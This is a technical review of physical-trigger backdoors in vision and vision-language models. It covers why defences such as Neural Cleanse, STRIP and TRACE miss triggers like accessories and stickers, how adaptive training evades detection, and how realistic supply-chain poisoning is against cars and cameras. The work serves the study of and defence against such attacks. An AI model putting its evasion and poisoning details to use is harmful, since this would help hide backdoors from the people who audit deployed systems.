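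The laser study has the best physical evidence, because it covers many signs, includes an untampered model for comparison and makes its photographs public. The ink study tested more conditions, but under controlled lighting and with fewer photographs. Neither study reports how the success rate changes with the car's speed, although precise timing is the main advantage of both triggers over a sticker.

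## Why defences against digital triggers miss physical ones

A defender usually has to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Most defences therefore look for a side effect of the backdoor, such as a group of training images that the model processes in an unusual way. Researchers identified these side effects mostly by studying digital triggers, and physical triggers often don't produce them.

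Easy tests have hidden some of the defences' weaknesses. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that over 73% of defences were tested on the tiny images of MNIST or CIFAR-10, and almost none against an attacker who knew about the defence. The review also repeated some of the tests with harder datasets and stealthier attacks, and the defences did much worse than first reported.

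Wenger and colleagues tested four well-known defences from 2018 and 2019 on their face recognition models, which used accessories worn by volunteers as triggers. The table gives the results at a poisoning rate of 25%, leaving out earrings, which hardly worked as a trigger. The figure for Neural Cleanse is the share of backdoored models it flagged. For Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, it is the share of poisoned training images they found, and for STRIP, the share of triggered inputs it caught.

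| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

### Neural Cleanse: a small change flips every input

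Neural Cleanse assumes that a backdoor reduces how much of an image must change to get the attacker's chosen output. Getting a clean face-recognition model to identify everyone as the CEO takes a large change to each image, but if the model has a backdoor triggered by a small square, changing the few pixels in that square is enough.

For each class $t$, the defence searches for the smallest patch that sends all clean images to that class:

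$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(\theta,\ (1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,\ t)\big]+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

Here $p$ is a pattern and $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers call this search trigger inversion because it works backwards from the model to the trigger.

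The defence then checks whether one class needs an unusually small mask. If $s_t$ is the mask size for class $t$, the score is

$$\frac{|s_t-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}_i\,|s_i-\mathrm{median}(s)|.$$

The MAD measures how much the sizes normally vary, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

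Suppose that nine clean classes need masks of 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels, and that the target class needs only 10. The median of all ten is 97.5 and the MAD is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 after the standard scaling by 1.4826. The target class scores 87.5/18.5, or 4.7, and the defence flags it because the score is above the cutoff of 2. If the trigger is a larger object and the target class needs 70 pixels, the median and the MAD stay the same, but the score falls to 27.5/18.5, or 1.5. The model passes, even though the target class still has the smallest mask. With these numbers, the defence catches only masks below about 60 pixels.

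This explains the results for sunglasses and the bandana, which cover much of the face, but not for the tattoos, which are small yet escaped detection in every model. Neural Cleanse puts the same patch in the same place on every picture, while a real tattoo's position, angle and shade vary between photographs. A fixed patch may therefore have to be larger than the tattoo to work on everyone. The percentages are also rough, because each trigger had only ten models, one for each choice of target.

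Other inversion methods also miss some kinds of trigger. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a method that works against one kind of attack may fail against another, so a defender who doesn't know the kind of trigger can't tell which method to trust.

### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures: poisoned images look different inside the model

These two defences use the trained model to check its training data. In the earlier example, the CEO's folder contains genuine pictures of the CEO and pictures of an employee in sunglasses. The model labels both "CEO", but for different reasons, so the two groups of pictures should activate different neurons.

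Activation Clustering takes all the images with one label, records their activations in a late layer of the network, and sorts the images into two groups with similar activations. If some of the images are poisoned, one group should be mostly clean and the other mostly poisoned.

Spectral Signatures instead gives each image a score:

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, $\bar h$ is the average for its label, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most. If the poisoned images differ strongly from the clean ones, $v$ should point from one group towards the other, and the poisoned images should get the highest scores. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

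When the triggers were real accessories, the network's activations for clean and triggered photographs were much more alike than with digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues measured correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between them. They think this is because the network may already use real objects such as glasses and bandanas as features in ordinary pictures, unlike a digital square. Retraining only the last two layers may also have contributed, because it gave the network little room to develop separate neurons for the trigger.

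Activation Clustering did worse than random selection. It flagged 41 to 54% of the poisoned photographs and 58 to 74% of the clean ones. In a training set with 428 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones showing sunglasses, removing 66% of the clean photographs and 47% of the poisoned ones would leave about 146 and 76. This would raise the poisoning rate from 25% to 34%.

Deleting the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retraining the model from scratch lowered the attack success rate by less than 2 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since more than 80 of the 143 poisoned photographs would have remained. Even if the defence had removed no clean photographs, these would have made up about 16% of the remaining data, and the attack worked at poisoning rates as low as 15%.

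However, the use of real objects as triggers may not be the only reason these defences failed. All the poisoned photographs go into one person's folder, which would then hold about 43 clean photographs and 143 poisoned ones. Both defences normally rely on the poison being a minority. Here the clean photographs were the minority, so a defence that looks for outliers could easily flag them instead. The attack by Chen and colleagues would be a fairer test, because the poison made up roughly a tenth of the folder.

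### STRIP: the trigger survives blending

STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming picture with several random clean pictures and measures how much the model's answer changes. An ordinary face mixed with other faces should produce many different answers, but a face with a strong trigger should produce the target almost every time.

The defence measures the spread of the answers by their entropy,

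$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to person $k$. With ten people, the entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one person and 3.3 if it considers all ten equally likely. STRIP rejects inputs whose average entropy is too low.

When STRIP blends a photograph with other pictures, a bright digital square stays visible, but a tattoo fades into the skin, hair or background of the other picture. The model then gives a range of answers, as it does for a harmless face. The two tattoos were the hardest triggers for STRIP to catch, but it also missed more than half of the photographs with sunglasses or a bandana.

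Wenger and colleagues set STRIP's threshold to reject 5% of harmless inputs. At a door used by 1,000 people a day, STRIP would therefore reject about 50 of them, while someone wearing the trigger sunglasses would still get past it 59% of the time.

### Searching for the accessory itself

Raj and colleagues designed a defence for wearable triggers in face recognition. It assumes that the attacker uses a common accessory, and tries to find out which one. The search has two stages:

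1. **Find a rough pattern.** For each person the model can name, the defence looks for a change $v$ that makes clean pictures look like that person to the model:
$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\theta,x+v,t)+\lambda_1\mathrm{TV}(v)+\lambda_2\|v\|_1\big].$$
The last term keeps the change small, and TV, the total variation, favours smooth patches with few edges. The result does not have to look like an object.
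2. **Match it to real accessories.** The defence compares the pattern with pictures of accessories, finds the position and size at which each one fits best, and pastes it onto clean faces. It then ranks the accessories by how often they make the model name the target person.

The researchers collected pictures of 50 sunglasses, hats, bow ties, fake moustaches and masks that were similar but not identical to the attacker's triggers, such as a different model of red sunglasses. In 74% of the backdoored networks, one of the five highest-ranked accessories had the same type and colour as the real trigger. The rate was 56% for a brute-force search that tried every accessory at many positions and sizes. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the rates fell to 68% and 38%.

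A version without the smoothness term, whose first stage is equivalent to Neural Cleanse, still reached 66% with the original collection. So Neural Cleanse's search can give useful clues about an accessory even if its final score, which depends on mask size, would miss the backdoor.

The search worked poorly when the trigger combined accessories, such as a red hat worn with a blue bow tie. The right accessories were among the top five in only 20% of cases. The combinations it found still made the model predict the target 89% of the time on average, so they would often be enough to show that something was wrong.

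The researchers ran these tests on networks they knew to be backdoored, with a known target. In a separate test, they used the defence to classify 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks. At their chosen threshold, it had a true positive rate of 94% but also flagged half of the clean networks. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, a buyer who checked 100 models would get about 50 false alarms for one real case.

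Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors, where an accessory makes a clean network more likely to predict one particular person. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe the same problem as "natural" Trojans, where a model has learned a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. A buyer may still want to reject such a model, but the alarm doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

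Software pasted the accessories onto faces in these experiments, so it is unclear how well the search works on a backdoor trained with photographs of people actually wearing them. The search is also limited to the objects in its collection, and a collection of hats and glasses would not include a strip of white tape.

### Scanning object detectors

Trigger inversion is harder for object detectors because the defender has to search over many boxes as well as classes, and an attack may make an object vanish instead of changing its label. Two scanners, Django and ODSCAN, adapt the method to detectors. Django gives more weight to the boxes that seem easiest to manipulate. ODSCAN narrows the search by assuming that the trigger is a local patch that turns one specific class into another.

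Such scanners can work well when the trigger fits their assumptions. In TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, teams had to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues report that a Purdue University team, which included developers of both scanners, reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. The AUROC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues also warn that trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, takes a lot of computing power, and can fail when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

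*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on attacks that affect every object in a scene, and ODSCAN classified every model as clean. One reason is that ODSCAN searches for a single-colour patch, whereas a trigger can be a chessboard pattern. A creased T-shirt with a cartoon bear doesn't fit this assumption either, nor does a trigger that isn't a patch, such as a person standing under an umbrella.

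The same paper proposes a defence called DistScan, which does not look for a trigger. It counts how often each class appears among a detector's raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates, and compares these shares with the class shares in the training data. The idea is that planting a backdoor makes the detector favour or avoid certain classes even in clean pictures. If $B$ is the distribution of predicted classes and $R$ is the distribution in the training data, the difference is

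$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(B+R),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. DistScan flags the model if $D$ is above a threshold.

DistScan averaged 97% accuracy across 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models. It raised a false alarm in one of the twelve test settings, where it flagged one clean model in 18. These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the same models. In 18 other settings with different attacks and detectors, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

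DistScan is also sensitive to its settings. With Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the minimum confidence for counting a prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut DistScan's accuracy from 95% to 68%.

Since DistScan ignores what the trigger looks like, it could in principle work as well on a T-shirt as on a digital square. However, its tests used only digital triggers, and the main tests used attacks that disrupt the whole scene. A backdoor that hides only people wearing a particular shirt may shift the class shares much less.

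### Checking each image in use

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which checks each image a detector receives by making two kinds of change to it. The defender needs only the detector's ordinary output and some public pictures, not its weights or training data.

The defence first blends the image faintly with different backgrounds. The detector's confidence for a real car or person varies with the background, because detectors also use the surroundings to recognise objects. Its confidence for a trigger that it reports as a person stays nearly the same, because the backdoor ties the pattern directly to the label. Very low variance in confidence therefore suggests a trigger.

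This can't reveal a disappearance attack, since a missing object has no confidence score. TRACE therefore also pastes a small stop sign at many positions. A detector normally finds the sign wherever it is, but near a disappearance trigger the sign vanishes too. When the sign covers the trigger, it becomes visible again, and hidden objects may reappear. The final score combines the two tests:

$$\mathrm{score}=\sigma(V_{\text{sign}})-\sigma(V_{\text{background}}),$$

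where $V_{\text{sign}}$ measures how much the results vary with the position of the sign, $V_{\text{background}}$ is the lowest variance of any object across the backgrounds, and $\sigma$ converts each value to a number between 0 and 1.

The background test can mistake real stop signs for triggers. The signs all look alike, so the detector recognises them with steady confidence, as it would a trigger. To avoid this, TRACE compares suspicious objects with a reference picture of their class and ignores close matches.

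On YOLOv5 with COCO images, TRACE's AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.97 for six attacks, while a version of STRIP adapted to detectors ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. The exception was an attack triggered by two ordinary objects appearing together, like the person and the umbrella, for which TRACE reached 0.82 on YOLOv5 and about 0.75 on the other two detectors. According to the supplement to the TRACE paper, images with such triggers are hard to separate from harmless ones because the objects are also normal parts of the scene.

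The tests included no photographs of a real object used to trigger a backdoor, so this is the closest they come to physical triggers. A sticker or T-shirt looks different in every photograph, so the model's confidence may also vary more than it does with a pasted pattern.

False alarms and slow processing would limit TRACE on live video. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images it catches, was 0.88. If those two shares were equal and half the test images had triggers, TRACE would wrongly flag about 12% of clean images, or three to four frames per second from a camera that records 30. The recommended settings also require about 80 extra runs of the detector per image. At 5 ms per run, the speed measured for YOLOv5 on a fast graphics card, the extra runs would take 0.4 seconds, which is acceptable at a security gate but too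 slow for a car.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade TRACE. For one disappearance attack, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58, close to guessing, while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. This result is less reassuring than their conclusion that TRACE resists such attackers because evading it weakens the attack. Only an attacker who controls the training could do this.

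### Retraining on clean images

A buyer who can't find a backdoor might try to remove it by retraining the model on trusted images. Dunnett and colleagues tested this on BadDet+, their attack that penalises the correct label. They retrained traffic sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images (about 2% or 4% of the clean training data) and repeated each test ten times with different images. They used ordinary fine-tuning and a variant called sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes.

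In most cases, the disappearance attack kept an attack success rate above 40% even after retraining with 100 images. The rate had started at 93% or more with fixed triggers, so retraining weakened the backdoor without making the detector safe. For misclassification, the older BadDet attack generally survived retraining better than BadDet+. These tests used pasted squares instead of real stickers.

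As with the T-shirt backdoor, the defence probably fails because the clean pictures don't show the trigger. Correctly labelled pictures of signs with the sticker would help, but to make them the buyer would need to know the trigger. Random resizing, which stops the image-scaling attack in *TransCAB*, wouldn't help once the backdoor is in the model.

TrojAI also produced a repair method that learns from examples. A team from SRI International trained a network on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them backdoored with patch triggers, to correct a suspicious model's activations. After correction, the backdoored models had 96% accuracy on clean images, and the attack success rate on triggered images fell to about 7%. But few buyers have a collection of backdoored models to train on, and a collection with only patch triggers might not teach the network to correct backdoors triggered by glasses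 or T-shirts. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

In the 2026 experiments by Dao and colleagues, a rare recent test on photographs of real triggers, one repair method did work well.

### What a buyer could run

| Defence | What it needs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and some clean images | No figure for physical triggers |
| Activation Clustering | Weights and the training data | 58–74% |
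| Spectral Signatures | Weights and the training data | No figure for physical triggers |
| STRIP | Output probabilities and some clean images | Set to 5% of inputs |
| Accessory search | Weights, about 200 clean images, pictures of accessories | Half of clean models |
| Django and ODSCAN | Weights and training data | ODSCAN: none in the whole-scene tests, where it flagged nothing |
| DistScan | Raw predictions, clean images, class counts from the training data | 0–6% of clean models |
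| TRACE | Ordinary output and public pictures | Perhaps 12% of images |
| Fine-tuning | Weights and clean images | Does not apply |

A company that trains its own model on purchased data could run any of these. Someone who buys a finished model usually doesn't get the training data, and so can't run Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures. Zhang and colleagues say that Django and ODSCAN also need training data, though *BEAGLE* describes trigger inversion in general as needing only a few clean images. DistScan needs only the class counts, but these would normally come from the seller, who could dishonestly adjust them to match the model. A customer who uses a model over the internet, without access to its weights, could run TRACE, and could also run STRIP if the service returns probabilities.

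A buyer of a face recognition system could also do a simple version of the accessory search by hand, photographing a few employees in different glasses, hats and scarves and checking whether the model starts to mistake them for one particular person. They might not need the exact trigger, since many other accessories activated Wenger and colleagues' bandana backdoor. But the wrong glasses did not activate the backdoors that Chen and colleagues planted, so a model that passes this test could still have a backdoor.

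## How realistic the attack is against deployed systems

An attack on a deployed system has to succeed at five stages. The attacker needs access to the training data or the model, the backdoor has to survive data cleaning and retraining, and the model has to pass its owner's tests. The attacker then has to get the trigger in front of the camera, and the model's error has to change what the system does. If each stage had a 50% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the attack would work about 3% of the time. Most experiments assume the attacker already has access and don't test whether the model's error changes the system's behavior.

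### Getting into the data or the model

The T-shirt attack poisoned about 3% of the training data, the face experiments needed 15 to 25%, and the main experiments with BadDet+ used 50%. A survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry gives some idea of whether an attacker could reach that much data (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Only 6.6% said their training data was open to outsiders, while 71.6% said it was not.

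Outsiders can still tamper with public data before a company downloads it. Among participants whose own training data was closed, 47% used no public data, about 20% took up to 15% of their data from public sources, and about 22% took more than a quarter. These shares are upper limits on what an attacker could alter, because nobody controls all the public data a company uses. If a company takes 10% of its images from public sources, an attacker would have to supply 30% of those images to poison 3% of the total, and could not poison 25%. Grosse and colleagues also reviewed 32 earlier papers on backdoors, 20 of which altered 10 to 30% of the data. Few participants took that share of their data from public sources.

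However, percentages can make the attack look harder than it is. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a dataset of 600,000, and the image-scaling attack worked with 20 in 14,000. An insider, such as an employee or a labelling contractor, also avoids the limits on public data.

An attacker can probably plant a backdoor more easily by supplying the model. In the survey, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Dunnett and colleagues consider control of training a realistic assumption, since companies outsource training, run it on rented servers or start from someone else's weights. An attacker who trains the model can use any poisoning rate. But the survey does not show who published the participants' models, and a model from a large developer is much harder to tamper with than one from an unknown account.

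The survey dates from mid-2023 and covers AI in general. Only 9% of participants worked in the car industry or for its suppliers, so the figures are a rough guide to camera systems.

### Surviving data cleaning and retraining

*BadCLIP++* provides some of the most recent evidence on pretrained models. It attacks CLIP, a widely used model with an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and can then classify a new picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana". The attacker adds a pattern resembling a QR code to some training images and inserts a phrase about the target, a banana, into their captions. The rest of each caption is unchanged and still fits the picture, which makes the poisoned pairs harder to spot than pairs with entirely false captions.

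With 0.3% of the pairs poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) on digital images was 99.99%. Of the three methods the researchers tried for filtering the training data, the best found 68% of the poisoned pairs, another found 58% but also flagged 29% of the clean ones, and the third found almost none. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean pairs did not weaken the backdoor, and the most effective of four fine-tuning defences lowered the ASR only to 96%. When the researchers reused the image encoder for other classification tasks, the ASR fell to 87% on ImageNet and 48% on CIFAR-10.

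Part of this persistence comes from extra terms in the training loss, which only an attacker who controls training can add. The researchers tested the poisoned data without that control by using data made for one CLIP model to train four others. The attack success rate was between 77% and 99%.

They then tested the triggers of six attacks as printed stickers on everyday objects.

| Attack | ASR, digital trigger | ASR, printed sticker |
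|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 17.9% |
| TrojVQA | 98.3% | 16.0% |
| VLTrojan | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| BadEncoder | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 65.0% |

The photographs were deliberately difficult, with bent, rotated and partly hidden stickers and varied light and distance. The 65% is therefore a fairly strong result for a printed trigger, and the zeros show that a digital success rate can predict little about physical success. *BadCLIP++* gives one rate for all conditions combined, but acknowledges that angle, light and partial covering still weaken the trigger.

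The tests of filtering and fine-tuning used digital triggers, and the sticker tests used models that nobody had tried to clean. A real attack would have to survive both the defenses and physical conditions. The combination seems to matter, because retraining weakened the T-shirt backdoor mostly in videos where the shirt was far from the camera.

### Passing the tests and placing the trigger

A rare trigger is unlikely to show up in a customer's tests. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains the trigger. A test set of 5,000 images then has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a single extra error would not stand out among the ordinary ones. The backdoor is easier to detect once the system is in use. If a fleet of cars sends a million images a day back to the manufacturer, about 100 of them would contain the trigger. Engineers could notice what those images have in common if they review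 the failures.

A trigger that the attacker wears is easier to place than a sticker that must be left on a road sign, because the wearer can choose when to use it and take the evidence away afterward.

### Why success per frame is not success per drive

The disappearance attack on stickered signs hid about 60% of the signs on Faster R-CNN, counted frame by frame. A car needs to recognise the sign only once. If $p_i$ is the chance that the attack hides the sign in frame $i$, and the frames are independent, the chance that it stays hidden in all $n$ frames is

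$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

With $p_i=0.6$ and 20 frames, this is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. A generation attack, which adds a false sign, has the opposite advantage. If it succeeds in frame $i$ with probability $q_i$, the chance that it works at least once is

$$P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i).$$

Even if each frame has only a 10% chance of producing the false sign, the chance over 20 frames is 88%.

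These results depend on how the car decides that it has seen a sign. Requiring three detections in a row protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. Under this rule, the attack that hides the sign in 60% of frames keeps it from registering in 44% of drives instead of 0.004%, while the false sign registers in less than 2% of drives instead of 88%. Hiding a sign becomes harder when the camera records more frames. At 50 km/h, a camera that takes 30 frames per second records about 108 of them between 60 and 10 m from the sign, and the chance of hiding the sign under the same rule falls below 1%.

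Frames from a real drive are not independent, because neighbouring frames show the same sticker in the same light from nearly the same angle. If the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, an attack that works in 60% of frames would hide the sign in every frame on 60% of drives and in no frame on the other 40%. The share of drives on which the sign stays hidden throughout lies between this case and the one where frames are independent, and only tests that count whole drives can measure it.

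Distance also makes the attack harder, because the car may be able to recognize a sign before it can detect the trigger on it. With the phone camera described earlier, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 35 pixels at 60 m, while a sticky note on it spans 3.5.

The same calculation applies to people. If a T-shirt hides its wearer in 99% of frames, the wearer has only a 5% chance of staying hidden throughout a ten-second, 300-frame video if the frames are independent, though correlation between frames would raise it. But an attacker at a door needs only one success. At the sticky note's 20% success rate between different days, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of getting in, unless the system locks after a few failures.

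### What commercial cars do

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used adversarial patches, not backdoors, to test sign recognition in four recent car models from some of the best-selling brands in the United States. They made the patches using public models and stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to hide the signs from the cars. In earlier tests by their inventors, the three patch methods had succeeded 52% of the time on average when transferred from one model to another.

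On the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three runs, and both involved stop signs and the same car. The tests took place at 8 km/h in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so they do not cover ordinary traffic.

The overall rate of 7% doesn't apply to backdoors, which are already inside the model that the attacker wants to fool. But the researchers' proposed explanation for part of the failure, that cars keep signs in memory, is still relevant. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, covered it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking software typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

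To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could register the sign. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, the success rates of attacks previously reported at about 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker knew the model completely. The car's memory helps an attacker who shows it a false sign, because a brief success can last until the car has passed the spot.

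The consequences of hiding a sign from a car may also be limited. Only two of the four cars recognised stop signs at all. The tests checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display, and a driver who looks at the road can still see the sign. Missing a sign is more dangerous when the car drives itself, but such a car may also have a map that lists the sign.

### Other sensors

Many self-driving cars also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and builds a cloud of points from the reflections. A sticker that fools the camera does not change the shape of this cloud, but a backdoor can also target the LiDAR.

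*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents such a backdoor. The trigger is a metal plate of about 20 by 30 cm, which costs less than $10 and sits on a car's rear window, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign. Its coating is titanium dioxide, the white pigment in many paints, which scatters the laser light in all directions and so returns a strong signal from most angles.

The attacker poisons public LiDAR data without access to the victim's model or training. This requires a digital version of the plate that resembles the real one. How brightly a rough surface reflects normally depends on the angle of the laser beam, which the attacker does not know for every scan, so the researchers averaged over the angles:

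$$R\approx\frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A+\frac{4B}{3\pi}\right).$$

Here $R$ is the brightness of the reflection, $\rho$ describes how much light the material scatters, and $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness. The number of points across the plate also shrinks in proportion to distance, as in a real scan. The poisoned labels either delete the car's box or change its size.

The researchers tested the backdoor on about 500 real recordings with the plate at various distances and positions. In the disappearance attack, 95% of the bounding boxes vanished on VoxelNet, a LiDAR detector. In the resizing attack, the attack success rate was 90 to 94% on three LiDAR detectors and 96% on MVX-Net, which combines LiDAR with a camera. The researchers define the success rate for resizing as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentage of attacks that succeed.

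The MVX-Net result matters most for deployed systems. The attacker changed only the LiDAR data, and the camera images still showed an ordinary car. A second sensor is therefore no safeguard if one backdoored network combines the data from both, because the network can learn to ignore the correct data. A separate emergency braking system with its own radar would still work.

Two of the study's comparisons weaken its claims. When the researchers gave the points of the digital plate random brightness values, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 92%, so modeling reflection added only four percentage points. Paper versions of the sign had an ASR of 46 to 51%. Unless an untampered detector would have made the same errors, other people's signs could often set off the backdoor by accident. The tests also scored individual recordings and did not measure whether a moving car would have braked.

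### Attacks that need no backdoor

An attacker who can fool a normally trained model has no reason to tamper with its training. Two examples from 2026 show how far attackers can fool such models.

The first involves Flock, whose roadside cameras read number plates and identify vehicles. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*, the security researcher Bill Swearingen ran about 31 million tests to develop a computer-generated pattern, covered a Toyota Yaris in it, and drove the car past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in August. The camera recorded the Yaris but apparently did not classify it as a car.

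That was a single test, and a later one was less impressive. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen said it would not save a picture if its confidence was below 75%. The camera still detected the car when its whole body was wrapped, and missed it only when the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The wrap is also extremely conspicuous. A backdoor could in principle achieve the same result with a bumper sticker, but the attacker would first need access to Flock's training data or model.

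Schneier (2026) argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust clothes sold to confuse cameras unless they have been seriously tested, and that a new version of the software could make them useless. Backdoors may be more durable, because a new version trained on the same poisoned data or built from the same pretrained model could inherit them.

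The second example is a stronger argument against bothering with a backdoor. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two pictures:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the lenses and $d$ the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 12 cm, an object 10 m away shifts by 12 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 8 or 16 pixels matches almost equally well. The software may then place the object at 15 m or 7.5 m.

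In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can exploit this effect to control the estimated distance. On one commercial camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. Deep learning models that estimate depth had a similar weakness. In a driving test, half a second of the attack made a popular self-driving framework brake hard.

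A false obstacle needs to appear only briefly, whereas hiding a stop sign would usually take longer than half a second. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Fences and other regular patterns can also make the software choose the wrong distance, without any attacker. The researchers developed a fix that recognises repeating patterns and prevents this error. Manufacturers who know about a weakness like this can look for it in every product, whereas a backdoor exists only in the models that someone has poisoned.

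### Weighing the risk

The attack is most concerning because the attacker can choose a harmless-looking trigger that nobody else knows about. A security team can search a clean model for adversarial patches just as an attacker would, but it can't easily guess that a particular T-shirt activates a backdoor. Shared pretrained models increase the danger because one poisoned model can reach many users. If 100 companies adopted it and the attack had a 3% chance of working against each, the attacker could expect about three successes. They might not know which companies were vulnerable, but they could test the trigger in front of a few cameras.

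The attacker has to gain access long before the attack and cannot easily test the finished system. False activations could also expose the backdoor. Someone who only wants to make a car brake or avoid identification usually has simpler options, such as a projector or a hat and mask.

On this evidence, the attack is most realistic for someone who supplies a model, or works for a company that does, and wants to get past a camera at close range without attracting attention. An outsider who poisons public images so that a sticker will hide a stop sign from production cars is much less likely to succeed.

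The experiments with physical triggers described here all used models that the researchers had backdoored themselves, and none documents a criminal or military use. Grosse and colleagues mention that one of their earlier studies reported cases of poisoning in the wild, but poisoning includes many attacks without a physical trigger. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, since victims could easily mistake a successful attack for an ordinary error.

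### Rules and programmes

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components, where appropriate. This requirement doesn't apply directly to many of the systems in these experiments. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as many door locks do. Cars fall under the EU's separate vehicle rules, and future legislation under those rules must take the Act's requirements into account. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

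UN Regulation 155 requires car manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and the EU has enforced it for all new cars since July 2024. Its list of threats covers manipulated software, updates and vehicle data, but does not specifically include poisoned training data. A manufacturer could therefore treat a vision model it buys as a supplier risk without checking it for backdoors.

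NIST's taxonomy gives buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary for these attacks but imposes no requirements on them. TrojAI, funded by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, produced detection methods and public test models, but no certificate that buyers could request from suppliers.
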